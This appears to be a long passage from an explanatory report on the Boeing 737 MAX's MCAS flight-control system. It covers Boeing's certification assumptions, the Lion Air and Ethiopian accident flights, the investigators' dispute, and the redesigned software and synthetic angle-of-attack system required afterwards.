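- They will immediately retrim, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight condition, to relieve the heavy control forces.
- They will carry out the memorised emergency procedure for the failure.

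Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. They are reasonable for a classic runaway stabilizer, in which the trim wheel beside the pilot's knee turns continuously. MCAS instead turned the wheel for up to 9 seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot had trimmed. The older speed trim system also turns the wheel by itself in normal flight, so a crew could easily have mistaken the first movement for routine.

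To test the assumptions, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a failed vane, which would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

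Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the stabilizer's movement, regardless of its cause. This makes sense when the cause doesn't change what the crew sees and hears. But a false high angle-of-attack reading would also set off a stall warning, which calls for lowering the nose, while the stabilizer was already pushing the nose down. The simulator tests therefore measured how quickly pilots handled one clear symptom, rather than the several conflicting ones that a real vane failure would have produced.

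Outside the normal envelope, in a wider region that airliners seldom enter, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous". This required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that region at the time. If p is the probability of the system failure itself, the requirement becomes

10⁻³ × p ≤ 10⁻⁷, so p ≤ 10⁻⁴

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this isn't a standard method, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure is meant for choosing flight-test cases. A false vane reading can also trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, where the analysis gave such a failure only the milder "major" rating.

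Failures of angle-of-attack sensors were not unusual. CNN, in an analysis cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept MCAS dependent on one.

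### What Boeing knew about slow pilots

Boeing had evidence against its response-time assumption from the start of the programme. In a simulator session that an engineer described on 1 November 2012, two test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn. One pilot recognised it and reacted in about 4 seconds, with help from the other crew member. The second test pilot took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

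The engineer asked colleagues whether training would make pilots quick enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow and rate the failure "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not lead to a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would probably have forced Boeing to add a second sensor or redesign the function.

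Boeing kept the "hazardous" classification, citing teamwork and training to recognise the runaway. Six versions of an internal document on MCAS, from 2015 to 2018, repeated the finding about the 10-second response in nearly the same words before and after the 2016 redesign. Boeing found no record of sending any of them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing about the slow response, the reliance on a single sensor or that the system could activate repeatedly.

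The test involved only two pilots, in a demanding manoeuvre rather than an ordinary climb. But they were test pilots working on the aircraft, and airline crews are likely to be slower. FAA test guidance often allows 1 second to recognise a malfunction and 3 more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support these figures. The 3-second figure is decades old, from when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

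MCAS could add substantial risk even if most crews responded as Boeing assumed. Suppose the vane that MCAS is using gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and one crew in 20 responds too slowly to save the aircraft. Then one flight in 2 million would crash for this reason alone. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. On these illustrative numbers, MCAS would more than double an aircraft's risk of a fatal crash.

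### An assessment in pieces

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted to the FAA. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents and reached separate groups at the agency. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

The rules for modified aircraft require a manufacturer to assess what it changes and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the rules did not require Boeing to assess them. But MCAS did change the consequence of a bad reading. The panel recommended that assessments also cover the parts of an aircraft that can affect the changed system.

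The demonstration of out-of-trim handling had a similar gap. The rule uses 3 seconds of trim movement. Boeing applied the pilots' flaps-up trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. The MCAS rate would have given 0.8 degrees. A single full MCAS command moved the stabilizer about four times as far as the demonstration did.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as familiar. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising that MCAS was new could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new. Both accounts can be true, since the FAA could have known that MCAS existed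 without knowing what it could do.

The agency wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, which set out how the aircraft would meet particular requirements, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed the agency would probably have written one if it had fully understood MCAS, because the system used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had not anticipated. The panel thought such a paper would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

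### Why pulling back did not stop MCAS

Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts nose-down trim. Boeing suppressed this interruption for MCAS because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling. In a wind-up turn, the manoeuvre for which Boeing designed MCAS, the pilot's pull raises the angle of attack past the threshold that activates it, so the interruption would have cancelled it.

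The suppression, however, made it unclear why a pilot was pulling on the column. The pilot could be in a tight turn, where MCAS is supposed to make the pull heavier, or could be trying to correct MCAS after a false reading. The column's position alone can't distinguish the two cases, and Boeing's logic treated every pull as the first kind. Comparing the two vanes would have caught many of the false readings. A designer could also let MCAS continue during a moderate pull but stop it during a hard one.

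Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with four features that the MAX version lacked. The MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, a derivative of the Boeing 767, uses at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has limited power to lower the nose. Pilots can also deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

Pulling the MAX's column still moved the elevator, and Boeing had concluded that the column alone could return the aircraft to level flight after an unintended movement. But in simulator tests, the Indonesian investigators found that the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not correct.

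Boeing's requirements for MCAS ruled out any "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and any interference with recovery from a dive. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, acknowledged to the committee that Boeing had assumed pilots would trim MCAS out, and that when they didn't, it put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

Boeing had long argued that the pilot should have the final say, and MCAS followed that principle in a narrow sense because it never limited how far the column could move. But it could repeatedly move the stabilizer, a larger surface than the elevator, against the pilot's input until even pulling the column fully back could not raise the nose.

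## What happened on the three flights where MCAS misfired

On three 737 MAX flights, a false reading from the left angle-of-attack vane triggered MCAS repeatedly. One crew switched off power to the stabilizer's trim motor and landed safely. The other two crews lost control, though one of them had also switched off power to the motor.

### How one bad vane set off many alerts

On both accident flights, the first sign of trouble was a stall warning at take-off, more than a minute before MCAS moved the stabilizer. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020), each angle-of-attack vane has two electrical outputs, one to the computer that runs the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and one to an air data unit. A fault in the vane itself can corrupt both outputs.

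The air data unit needs the angle of attack to correct its pressure readings. It works out altitude from static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air outside, and airspeed from the difference

q = p_total − p_static

where total pressure includes the effect of the aircraft's motion. Air flowing around the fuselage disturbs the static reading by an amount that depends on the angle of attack. On Ethiopian 302, the false angle made the corrected static pressure too high. Higher pressure means lower altitude, and it also makes q smaller, so the captain's displays showed the aircraft both lower and slower than it was.

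The airspeed and altitude errors are consistent with each other. At one point the captain's display showed 308 knots when the correct reading was 332, and it showed an altitude about 1,000 feet too low. By the standard relation between airspeed and pressure, the speed error requires a static-pressure error of about 28 hectopascals, nearly 3 percent of normal sea-level pressure. At that height, a pressure error of this size would shift the altitude reading by about 1,000 feet.

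The displays warn the pilots when the two sides' airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots, or their altitudes by more than 200 feet, for 5 seconds. The pilots had no indication of which side was wrong. On Ethiopian 302, the air data unit never marked its output as invalid, so no failure flag replaced the bad numbers. The false angle of attack also raised the calculated minimum speed. On both accident flights, the "too slow" and "too fast" bands on the captain's speed scale eventually met, leaving no speed that looked safe.

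The alerts suggested a stall or an airspeed problem, and none indicated a problem with the stabilizer. The NTSB found that the crews had no tool for identifying the most effective response, and it cites research showing that competing alerts narrow attention and delay the right action. It compares the accidents with the loss of the Air France A330 over the Atlantic, where a series of failure messages didn't help the crew recognise that their airspeed probes were blocked.

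### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started at take-off and stayed on for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds. According to the NTSB, the pilots trimmed it back, and this happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When he restored power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again and left it off. The crew continued to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

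Briefly restoring the power was a useful test because it showed that the problem came through the trim motor, regardless of what the stall warning and airspeed displays suggested. The crew had also countered the earlier inputs, so the aircraft was probably close to trim when the captain cut the power. They would then have had little trimming left to do with the hand wheel.

The crew ran the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabilizer. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that gives the column its feel. He didn't report the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The aircraft flew again the next morning with the same vane.

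This flight shows that a crew could recover from a false MCAS activation. But the crew recognised the problem only after several nose-down movements, whereas Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond correctly within seconds.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta at about 06:20 local time on 29 October. The captain was flying, and the first officer handled the radio and checklists. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out the airspeed and altitude disagreements.

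The flaps were fully retracted two minutes after take-off, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units (degrees, where zero is full nose-down). The captain asked for the first flap setting and trimmed nose-up for 5 seconds. Extending the flaps kept MCAS from activating again for more than two and a half minutes.

The crew probably didn't know this. They retracted the flaps again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of why. MCAS resumed as soon as the flaps were up. The captain had asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure almost four minutes earlier, but the first officer had trouble finding it and started reading it only 10 seconds before MCAS came back.

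Over about the next five minutes, the captain countered 21 MCAS commands with his trim switches. Most lasted between 3 and 7 seconds. The first officer kept working through the airspeed checklist while air traffic control gave the crew several new headings. The captain then asked the first officer to take over flying. Nothing in the published sequence suggests that the captain mentioned the repeated trimming.

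The first officer trimmed nose-up for 3 seconds as he took control, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units. After that the recorder shows:

| MCAS command | Stabilizer after it | First officer's trim in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 3 seconds | below 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 more |
| 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |
| Until the recording ended | not given | none |

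Meanwhile the first officer's pull on the column rose from 65 to 82 and then 93 pounds. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was asking air traffic control to keep other aircraft clear of their altitude, answered that it was OK. About a minute after the first officer took control, the aircraft hit the sea.

### Ethiopian 302

The left vane on Ethiopian 302 failed just after lift-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right vane showed about 15. The left vane's heater failed at the same moment, which suggests that a single event caused both failures. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's final report, describes the rest of the flight from flight recorder data.

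The captain called for the autopilot twice, and each time a disconnect warning sounded. The autopilot engaged on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet above the ground, but it was also using the false data. It lowered the nose to reach an incorrect minimum speed, then disconnected after 32 seconds. The crew had meanwhile selected flaps up. Four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated.

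The next table measures time from that activation, when the stabilizer was at 4.6 units. All the positions are recorded values except the 0.4 in the fourth row, which is calculated from MCAS's trim rate.

| Time | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 0:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS starts again | |
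| 0:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, stopping MCAS after about 7 | about 0.4, then 2.3 |
| 0:38 | Crew moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | Third MCAS command | No movement |
| 3:11 | Power is back, and the crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer well nose-down, with the aircraft at 332 knots and accelerating. The nose rose when both pilots pulled back on their control columns and sank when only one did.

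The engines stayed near take-off power throughout. The autothrottle would normally have changed to a climb setting, but the flight management computer had detected that the left and right airspeeds didn't match and had stopped sending it valid commands. The crew got no explicit alert about this. They could have pulled the thrust levers back by hand, and an overspeed warning sounded for the last two and a half minutes of the flight.

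The first officer tried the hand wheel for a few seconds and said it wasn't working. About a minute and a quarter later, the crew apparently restored power to the trim motor. The voice recorder recorded a click, and the data recorder logged two short electric trim inputs, which it logs only when both cutout switches are in the normal position. MCAS activated for the last time five seconds after the second input. Over the next few seconds, the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began, with the aircraft diving at more than 40 degrees and about 500 knots.

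### The trim account

At MCAS's 0.27 degrees per second and the pilots' 0.2, m seconds of MCAS followed by t seconds of pilot trim change the stabilizer's position by

Δ = 0.2t − 0.27m

To fully reverse MCAS's trim, the pilot has to hold the trim switch for 1.35 seconds for every second that MCAS ran. We can compare each pilot's recorded inputs with this ratio only approximately, because the recorder's times are in whole seconds.

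| Pilot | MCAS ran for | Pilot trimmed back for | Ratio | Recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 captain, from his second countered command in the long series | 94 s | 116 s | 1.23 | 6.2 to 4.8 |
| Lion Air 610 first officer | 23 s | 8 s | 0.35 | 5.4 to 0.3 |
| Ethiopian 302 captain, before the cutout | 16 s | 11 s | 0.69 | 4.6 to 2.3 |

In five minutes, MCAS commanded about 25 degrees of nose-down trim, ten times its limit for a single command, and the Lion Air captain reversed all but 1.4 degrees of it. He could probably have continued for some time, but the nose-down trim would have slowly built up, and he had little attention left for finding the cause.

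Shorter trim inputs fail quickly. Suppose MCAS runs for 8 seconds, the pilot trims back for 2, and MCAS waits its usual 5 seconds before starting again. Each 15-second cycle lowers the stabilizer setting by a net 1.76 degrees. Starting from 5.5 units, the stabilizer is down to 0.2 after three cycles, or 45 seconds. The numbers are illustrative, but they're close to what happened to the first officer.

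A 2-second input isn't an obvious mistake, though. Pilots normally trim in short bursts until the column feels lighter, which works when the aircraft isn't trimming against them. The first officer had spent the previous minutes reading a checklist, so he had no reason to know that this aircraft needed much longer inputs.

### What each way of resisting could do

Pulling the column back kept both aircraft climbing or roughly level for a while, but it took a lot of strength. With the cutout switches off on Ethiopian 302, the crew's pull averaged 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. In simulator sessions in Addis Ababa, two pilots pulling together under similar conditions raised the nose to between 5 and 10 degrees, and they judged the force unbearable for the time they held it. A pilot tried to return for landing using only the elevator and failed. On Ethiopian 302, the nose kept dropping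 during the last pull, which the final report lists as 110 pounds in one place and 180 in another.

The trim switches were the most effective control, even though MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* concludes that the crew eventually could not oppose MCAS with either the column or the electric trim. That may be true of the final dive, but the stabilizer still responded to the two short inputs about half a minute before impact. Holding the switch for about 12.5 seconds would have recovered 2.5 degrees, and MCAS wouldn't have interrupted. In principle, the crew could have done that and then cut the power again within five seconds of releasing the switch.

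Boeing also designed MCAS to be able to move the stabilizer further nose-down than the pilots could with their electric trim switches. With the flaps up, the switches can't move it below about 3.9 units, according to data that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau obtained from Boeing. MCAS moved it to 1.0 on Ethiopian 302 and 0.3 on Lion Air 610.

Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, as the Lion Air 610 crew found by accident. A crew could use this deliberately only if they knew about it, and only at fairly low speed, because air loads can damage extended flaps. Ethiopian 302 was soon flying much too fast to extend them safely.

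The cutout switches stopped every MCAS command on the two flights where crews used them, but they also left the stabilizer almost fixed in place. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that the trim on Ethiopian 302 drifted from 2.3 to 2.1 units with the power off, for reasons that remain unclear. The two flights probably turned out differently because the Ethiopian crew cut the power while their aircraft was still far out of trim, whereas the other crew had countered MCAS first.

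The only remaining way to move the stabilizer was the hand wheel, which takes about 15 turns per degree. Ethiopian 302 needed about 40 turns. In December 2019, investigators measured the force needed to turn the wheel on a Boeing test rig.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | A bit harder, still possible with one hand |
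| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky, and 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5° out of trim | 30–40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The rig couldn't simulate the accident flight's 2.5 degrees of mistrim, for which the manufacturer calculated a force of 42 to 53 pounds, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The article also explains that two remedies worked against each other, because pulling the column back puts load on the elevator, which makes the stabilizer harder to turn by hand. Letting go of the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped while the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield. The Air Current reports that a pilots' video channel recreated the problem in a simulator of the previous 737 generation, which has the same kind of wheel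 but no MCAS.

Slowing down would have had limited benefit, because a stabilizer stuck at 2.5 units is further out of trim at low speed. In the Addis Ababa simulator, it was 2.8 units out of trim at 300 knots and 4.3 at 220, so the slower aircraft needed about 65 turns of the trim wheel instead of 42. The wheel wouldn't move at 250 or 300 knots, even with both pilots on it, and it barely moved at 220. The training simulator wasn't an exact copy of the aircraft, and its wheel felt lighter than the Boeing rig's at high speed. But its results suggest that once the crew had cut electrical power to the stabilizer trim at 2.3 units, reducing thrust alone wouldn't have made it practical to trim by hand.

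### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause of the accident as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which they traced to the false angle-of-attack data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 notes that the investigators focused solely on MCAS, and that the American and French investigation agencies, the NTSB and BEA, took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments.

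The NTSB (2022) said that it published its comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. It complained, and repeated in a second release, NTSB (2023), that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, but it didn't dispute that MCAS had pushed the nose down. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that managing the event properly under the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". BEA also thought the report didn't examine the pilots' performance deeply enough, according to Aviation Week text reproduced in Grams luftfartsblogg's *French, U.S. Investigators* (2023).

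The flight recorder data support several of these criticisms. The captain responded to the first MCAS command, which lasted 9 seconds, with about 2 seconds of trim. The crew cut power to the trim motor before the aircraft was back in trim, and they left the engines near take-off power after the overspeed warning began. They later restored power to the trim motor, although the FAA had directed crews after the Lion Air accident to leave it off for the rest of the flight. They then made only two brief trim inputs.

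Their preparation also deserved more attention. The first officer had 361 flight hours in total, and the captain had 8,122, but only 103 of those were on the MAX. According to Aviation Week, regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for unwanted stabilizer movement but had not required formal training.

Some evidence supports the Ethiopian position too, including the NTSB's own 2019 report, which found that Boeing's assumptions hadn't accounted for the effect of so many alerts on pilots. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches within 38 seconds of the first activation, while the column was shaking, the displays disagreed and ground-proximity alerts were sounding. Speed rose from 267 to 332 knots in that time, so each degree of mistrim had about 55 percent more effect by the end. The procedure then left them with a manual trim wheel that the first officer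 couldn't move. They broke the FAA's instruction by restoring power to the electric trim, but by then it was probably the only thing that could have saved them. The way they used it was a more serious error than restoring the power.

The two sides also address somewhat different questions. The NTSB's statement is probably correct about what was possible, since a long press on the trim switch before the cutout would have changed the outcome. But it doesn't establish how many crews would have managed this. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

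Ethiopia's finding identifies the cause whose removal would have protected every crew, including inexperienced ones, but it doesn't explain the whole flight. Even on an aircraft without MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading can produce a stall warning, unreliable speed readings and an autothrottle that doesn't reduce power. A crew that leaves the thrust up in those conditions could still get into serious trouble, and fixing MCAS doesn't prepare them for that.

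## How the rebuilt MCAS is kept from overpowering the pilot

In November 2020 the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, provided operators installed new flight control software. The aircraft kept MCAS because it still needed MCAS to meet the rules on column forces and Boeing had not presented an alternative. A single MCAS command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The new software changes when MCAS may start, what makes it stop and how far its commands can move the stabilizer in total.

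### Comparing the vanes

Both accidents began with a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane, so MCAS now uses both vanes. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off MCAS and the older speed trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief, real differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower threshold would catch smaller errors but would also switch MCAS off more often when nothing was wrong.

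When the vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, MCAS uses the middle one of three numbers:

α_used = middle of (α_left, α_right, previous α_used)

The middle value changes only when both vanes read above it or both read below it. Say the right vane is steady at 3 degrees and a faulty left vane swings between 1 and 5. Once the middle value reaches 3, it stays there, whereas an average would swing between 2 and 4. Without this filtering, a reading that kept crossing the activation threshold could look like a series of separate high-angle events.

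A member of the public pointed out to the FAA that a constant error just under 5.5 degrees passes the comparison. By the formula, MCAS then follows the vane with the lower reading as the angle rises and the one with the higher reading as it falls. A vane that reads too high therefore wouldn't trigger MCAS early, though it could delay the reset afterwards. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the software mandatory, the FAA replies that it tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the design safe.

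### One command per event

The original MCAS rearmed whenever the pilot released the trim switches. The new version starts only if the measured angle of attack rises past a threshold while the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. It can't start again until the angle has fallen well below that threshold.

Using the trim switches now only pauses MCAS. If the angle of attack is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switches, MCAS may continue, but its total movement during one event can't exceed a single command. Under the old logic, a pilot who trimmed back for one second after each full command was 6.9 degrees out of trim after three commands. The same pilot would now be at most 2.3 degrees out.

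### A limit on the stabilizer's position

Repeated commands from the original MCAS could overpower the elevator. The computers now check how far the stabilizer is from where it was when MCAS first activated. If that distance reaches a limit, they switch off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight.

Boeing set this limit so that pilots can control pitch with the column alone. If a and b are again the effects of one degree of stabilizer and one degree of elevator, the limit has to satisfy

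(a/b) · i_limit + δ_reserve ≤ δ_max

where δ_max is the available elevator travel and δ_reserve is the part the pilot needs for manoeuvring. As an illustration, if each degree of stabilizer costs 2 degrees of elevator, and the pilot has 15 degrees and needs 5 for manoeuvring, the limit is 5 degrees. The FAA doesn't expect MCAS to reach the limit, because the other changes should stop it first.

The column can be hard to pull even when the pilot has enough elevator. The Ethiopian 302 crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds when the stabilizer was 2.3 degrees below its position at the first MCAS activation. One full command from the new MCAS could leave an aircraft about as far out of trim.

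However, a pilot can now use the electric trim switches to reverse an MCAS movement without triggering another. The FAA attributes the high forces on the Ethiopian aircraft's trim wheel to mistrim combined with flying above the maximum operating speed. The agency tested the wheel up to that speed, with more mistrim than the new MCAS can produce, and found that turning it did not take exceptional strength.

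### Computers that check each other

A flight control computer can also issue a wrong trim command when its sensors are working. This problem came up in simulator testing of a hypothetical processor and memory fault in the redesign, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent expert review. The FAA considered the fault extremely remote, but surviving it depended on the crew acting in time.

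Boeing had both computers calculate the trim command and compare the results. A counter counts up while the results disagree and back down while they agree. When it reaches one second, the computer that detected the error blocks the other's trim commands and takes over. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves about 0.27 degrees in that second, a quarter of what it would move in the 4 seconds Boeing had allowed for a pilot to respond.

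The two computers use the same input data for this check, so a false vane reading would cause the same error in both. Comparing the vane readings catches that failure, but it can't detect a faulty processor.

### The Lion Air error in the new software

The left vane on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Suppose the true angle of attack is 5 degrees, so the right vane reads 5 and the left reads 26. The new software would handle the error as follows.

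1. At take-off the flaps are out, and MCAS can't act. The false reading still sets off the captain's stick shaker and corrupts his airspeed and altitude, because the new software doesn't change those systems.
2. Once the flaps are up, the computers start comparing the vanes. The difference is 21 degrees, almost four times the threshold.
3. After the set time, the computers switch off MCAS and speed trim, and warning lights report the failure. The stabilizer has not moved, and the crew has nothing to do about MCAS.
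4. Suppose the comparison somehow failed. The left reading was already high before the flaps came up, so it wouldn't make the required change from low to high unless it first dropped below the threshold. MCAS would not start.
5. Suppose MCAS started anyway. One command could move the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.6 units at most. The captain's first trim input lasted 5 seconds, which would recover 1 degree, and MCAS would not begin a new command when he released the switch.

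On the actual flight, MCAS commanded about 25 degrees of nose-down movement in five minutes. The new software should command none after this failure, and no more than 2.5 degrees even if two of its safeguards failed. The crew would still have had a shaking column and conflicting airspeed readings, but the aircraft would have stayed in trim while they dealt with these problems.

### What two vanes cannot settle

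Readings of 5 and 26 degrees show that at least one vane is wrong, but not which one. With three vanes, an Airbus can ignore a reading that disagrees with the other two and keep its protection working. The MAX has only two vanes, so it turns MCAS off when they disagree.

Families of the Ethiopian 302 victims and BALPA, the British pilots' union, were among those who told the FAA that the aircraft needed at least three angle-of-attack values. The agency answered that a function has to keep working after a single failure only if the aircraft can't fly and land safely without it. If a pilot reaches a high angle of attack with MCAS off, the control column feels lighter than it should, but pushing it forward still lowers the nose.

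This reasoning is sound for MCAS itself. Suppose the angle-of-attack vanes disagree on one flight in 100,000, and an aircraft reaches MCAS's range on one flight in 10,000. If the two events are independent, both happen on one flight in a billion. They probably aren't independent, since a crew with unreliable airspeed readings is more likely to fly too slowly. But even if a vane disagreement made a high angle of attack 100 times more likely, both would happen on one flight in 10 million, and the control column would feel too light, which wouldn't necessarily cause a crash.

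The argument doesn't cover the other systems that use the vanes. Switching off MCAS doesn't correct false airspeed and altitude readings or stop a false stall warning.

The new MCAS still relies on one vane in some cases. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in a vane's circuit, it discards that reading and MCAS continues with the other. BALPA and Turkey's aviation regulator were among those who objected to this. The FAA replied that an undetected failure of the second vane on the same flight was extremely improbable and would cause only one MCAS command, which the pilots could control.

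The same limit applies when both vanes fail in the same way. If birds break off both vanes, the counterweight inside each sensor falls and produces a high reading, so the two sensors could agree on a false value. The FAA considers this even less likely than two separate failures.

### A synthetic source and a switch for the stick shaker

In 2020, several pilots' unions also asked the FAA for a procedure to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The agency refused because some pilots can't easily reach the breakers from their seats, and a crew under pressure might pull the wrong one. It accepted that a false stick shaker is distracting but found that it doesn't affect control of the aircraft.

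Canada's regulator took the distraction more seriously. It concluded that the noise and vibration affect pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and it required Boeing to add a switch to silence the stall warning, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). A dedicated switch avoids most of the FAA's objections to circuit breakers, but it creates a new risk that a crew will silence a genuine warning. Knowing which vane has failed helps pilots avoid this mistake.

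Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* describes Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system as a third source of data that Europe's regulator, EASA, required when it agreed to the MAX's return. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* says that the one regulator that asked for better angle-of-attack data didn't make it a condition of returning to service. The two accounts are compatible if EASA let the aircraft fly first and expected the system later.

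The system doesn't add a third vane. Five software monitors check whether each existing vane behaves as a working one should at that point in the flight. Boeing gives three examples:

- As the aircraft lifts its nose at take-off, the reading should rise briefly.
- Once the aircraft has built up enough speed after take-off, the reading should be near zero.
- A vane that swings to a very high reading and loses its heater current has probably hit something.

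If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which side has failed. The software can identify the bad vane because it compares each one with an expected pattern as well as with the other vane. The Lion Air vane would probably have failed the near-zero check. The Ethiopian vane's readings closely fit the collision pattern, since they jumped to 74.5 degrees just as its heater failed.

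Turkey's regulator and Ethiopian Airlines had proposed this kind of detection to the FAA in 2020, including a check for a heater failure combined with a sudden jump. The FAA replied that its regulations didn't require it.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and say the new monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but the monitors could still miss some failures. If the records contained 100 failures, for example, a true miss rate of about 3 percent would be consistent with catching them all. The monitors may also do better on past failures than on new kinds, especially if the engineers used the same records to design them. A vane that freezes at a believable cruising angle, as two did on the Lufthansa A321, should be harder to recognise than one reading 74 degrees.

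Congress made both changes mandatory in December 2022. The law, as described in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest MAX. Starting one year after that date, newly built MAX aircraft need both features to receive an airworthiness certificate. Starting three years after it, no MAX may fly without them. Boeing has to pay for the upgrades, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

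The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. Aviation Week reports that Boeing had already started installing the wiring on the production line. As of June 2026, Boeing planned to make the system standard on new MAX aircraft after the certification and then offer a retrofit for those in service. So most of the existing fleet was probably still flying without it in late 2026, nearly eight years after the first accident.

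### The column, the cutout switches and the KC-46

Pulling back on the column still doesn't stop an MCAS command. Two commenters asked the FAA to make the column switches work more like those on earlier 737s. The agency declined for the same reason Boeing had originally kept the switches from interrupting MCAS.

The MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker does yield to the control column, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's investigation is also the source for the other KC-46 features in the table.

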